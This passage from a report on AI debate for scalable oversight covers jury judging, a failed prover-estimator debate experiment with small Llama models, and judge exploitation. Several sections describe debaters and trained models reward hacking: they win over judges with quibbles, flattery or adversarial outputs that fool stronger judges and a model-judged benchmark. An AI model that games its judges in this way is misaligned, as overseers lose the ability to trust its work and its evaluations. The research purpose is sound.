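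Carro and colleagues conclude from both experiments that debate training is promising, but that stopping debaters from exploiting the judge remains an unsolved problem. One proposed remedy is a jury, since different judges may not share the same weaknesses. In their own debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a weighted vote among several people raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. None of the group methods significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges, even with more judges. The debaters had not been trained against any judge, so it is unclear how well a jury would resist a critic with such training.

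### Prover-estimator debate with small models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to deal with obfuscated arguments. It did badly in its first training test, which Guan and Hou (2026) presented in *When Debate Fails* at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They used QuALITY questions and small Llama models, starting with a one-billion-parameter model.

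Each debate began with the claim that a certain answer was correct. The prover (Alice's role in the theory) broke claims into smaller ones, and the estimator (Bob's role) gave the probability that each was true. When they reached a simple enough claim, a stronger commercial model judged whether it was true.

The two models trained differently. For each claim, the estimator's penalty was the Brier score,

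(*y* − *p*)²,

where *p* is its probability and *y* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. An estimator that always says 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25. The prover trained by reinforcement learning, earning rewards for finding the estimator's mistakes and for breakdowns that led to correct answers. Following the theory, the estimator updated its weights more often, five times for each update to the prover.

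Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without clear improvement. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Its KL divergence, which measures how far its behaviour had moved from the original model's, stayed almost flat. Versions with three billion and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to train.

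Guan and Hou conclude that a protocol can reward honesty at equilibrium without giving gradient-based training a path to that equilibrium. They consider this a structural problem that a lack of scale doesn't fully explain. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, though they may be right. The prover was updated once every five iterations, so it had only about 20 updates in a run of 100 iterations, and the flat KL divergence means that they hardly changed it. It was still more or less a prompted debater, and it debated poorly. In a sample debate, the smaller claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 even though it could read the story.

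The debates were also too short to contain the long, tangled arguments the protocol is meant to handle, and the researchers didn't measure obfuscation. But the experiment shows that good incentives can't make up for models that lack the basic skills the protocol needs. Guan and Hou recommend first making sure the final checks are reliable, then teaching the estimator to give sensible probabilities, and only then training both models together.

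### Mathematics and tasks without a checkable answer

Maths problems allowed reward hacking to be measured exactly because software could check every final answer. When the DeepMind model trained on correct answers, its reward was much higher on the training problems than on new ones, but this gap was much smaller when it trained on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on many different questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to each problem. A trick that fools the judge on a few problems may therefore work on many others. If so, a few exploitable tasks could badly damage training that covers many kinds of work.

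Researchers would most like to use debate on fuzzy tasks, such as summarising long documents, doing open-ended research or weighing conflicting values. In these tasks, a judge has less to check arguments against. In a maths debate, the judge can redo a calculation and find that a confident objection is false, but a persuasive or flattering argument about a summary may be much harder to tell from a sound one. The critic's quibbles could also become more effective. They seldom won a majority of verdicts in maths, where problems usually have one sensible reading, but almost any research plan or essay is open to some reasonable-sounding complaint.

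Researchers would also find such failures harder to notice. For fuzzy tasks, Kenton and colleagues suggest training small models and using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, in place of correct answers. That judge could also be fooled. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict earned high scores from a stronger "gold-standard" judge by learning to write adversarial outputs, which exploit weaknesses in judge models. These outputs also scored well on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark that uses a model as its judge. The training judges had learned from the stronger judge's reasoning, so they may have picked up its weaknesses along with its standards. An unrelated judge might have been harder to fool. But researchers who relied on a stronger judge alone in a debate experiment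 could report rising quality when the proposer, the critic or both had only found arguments that work on judge models in general.
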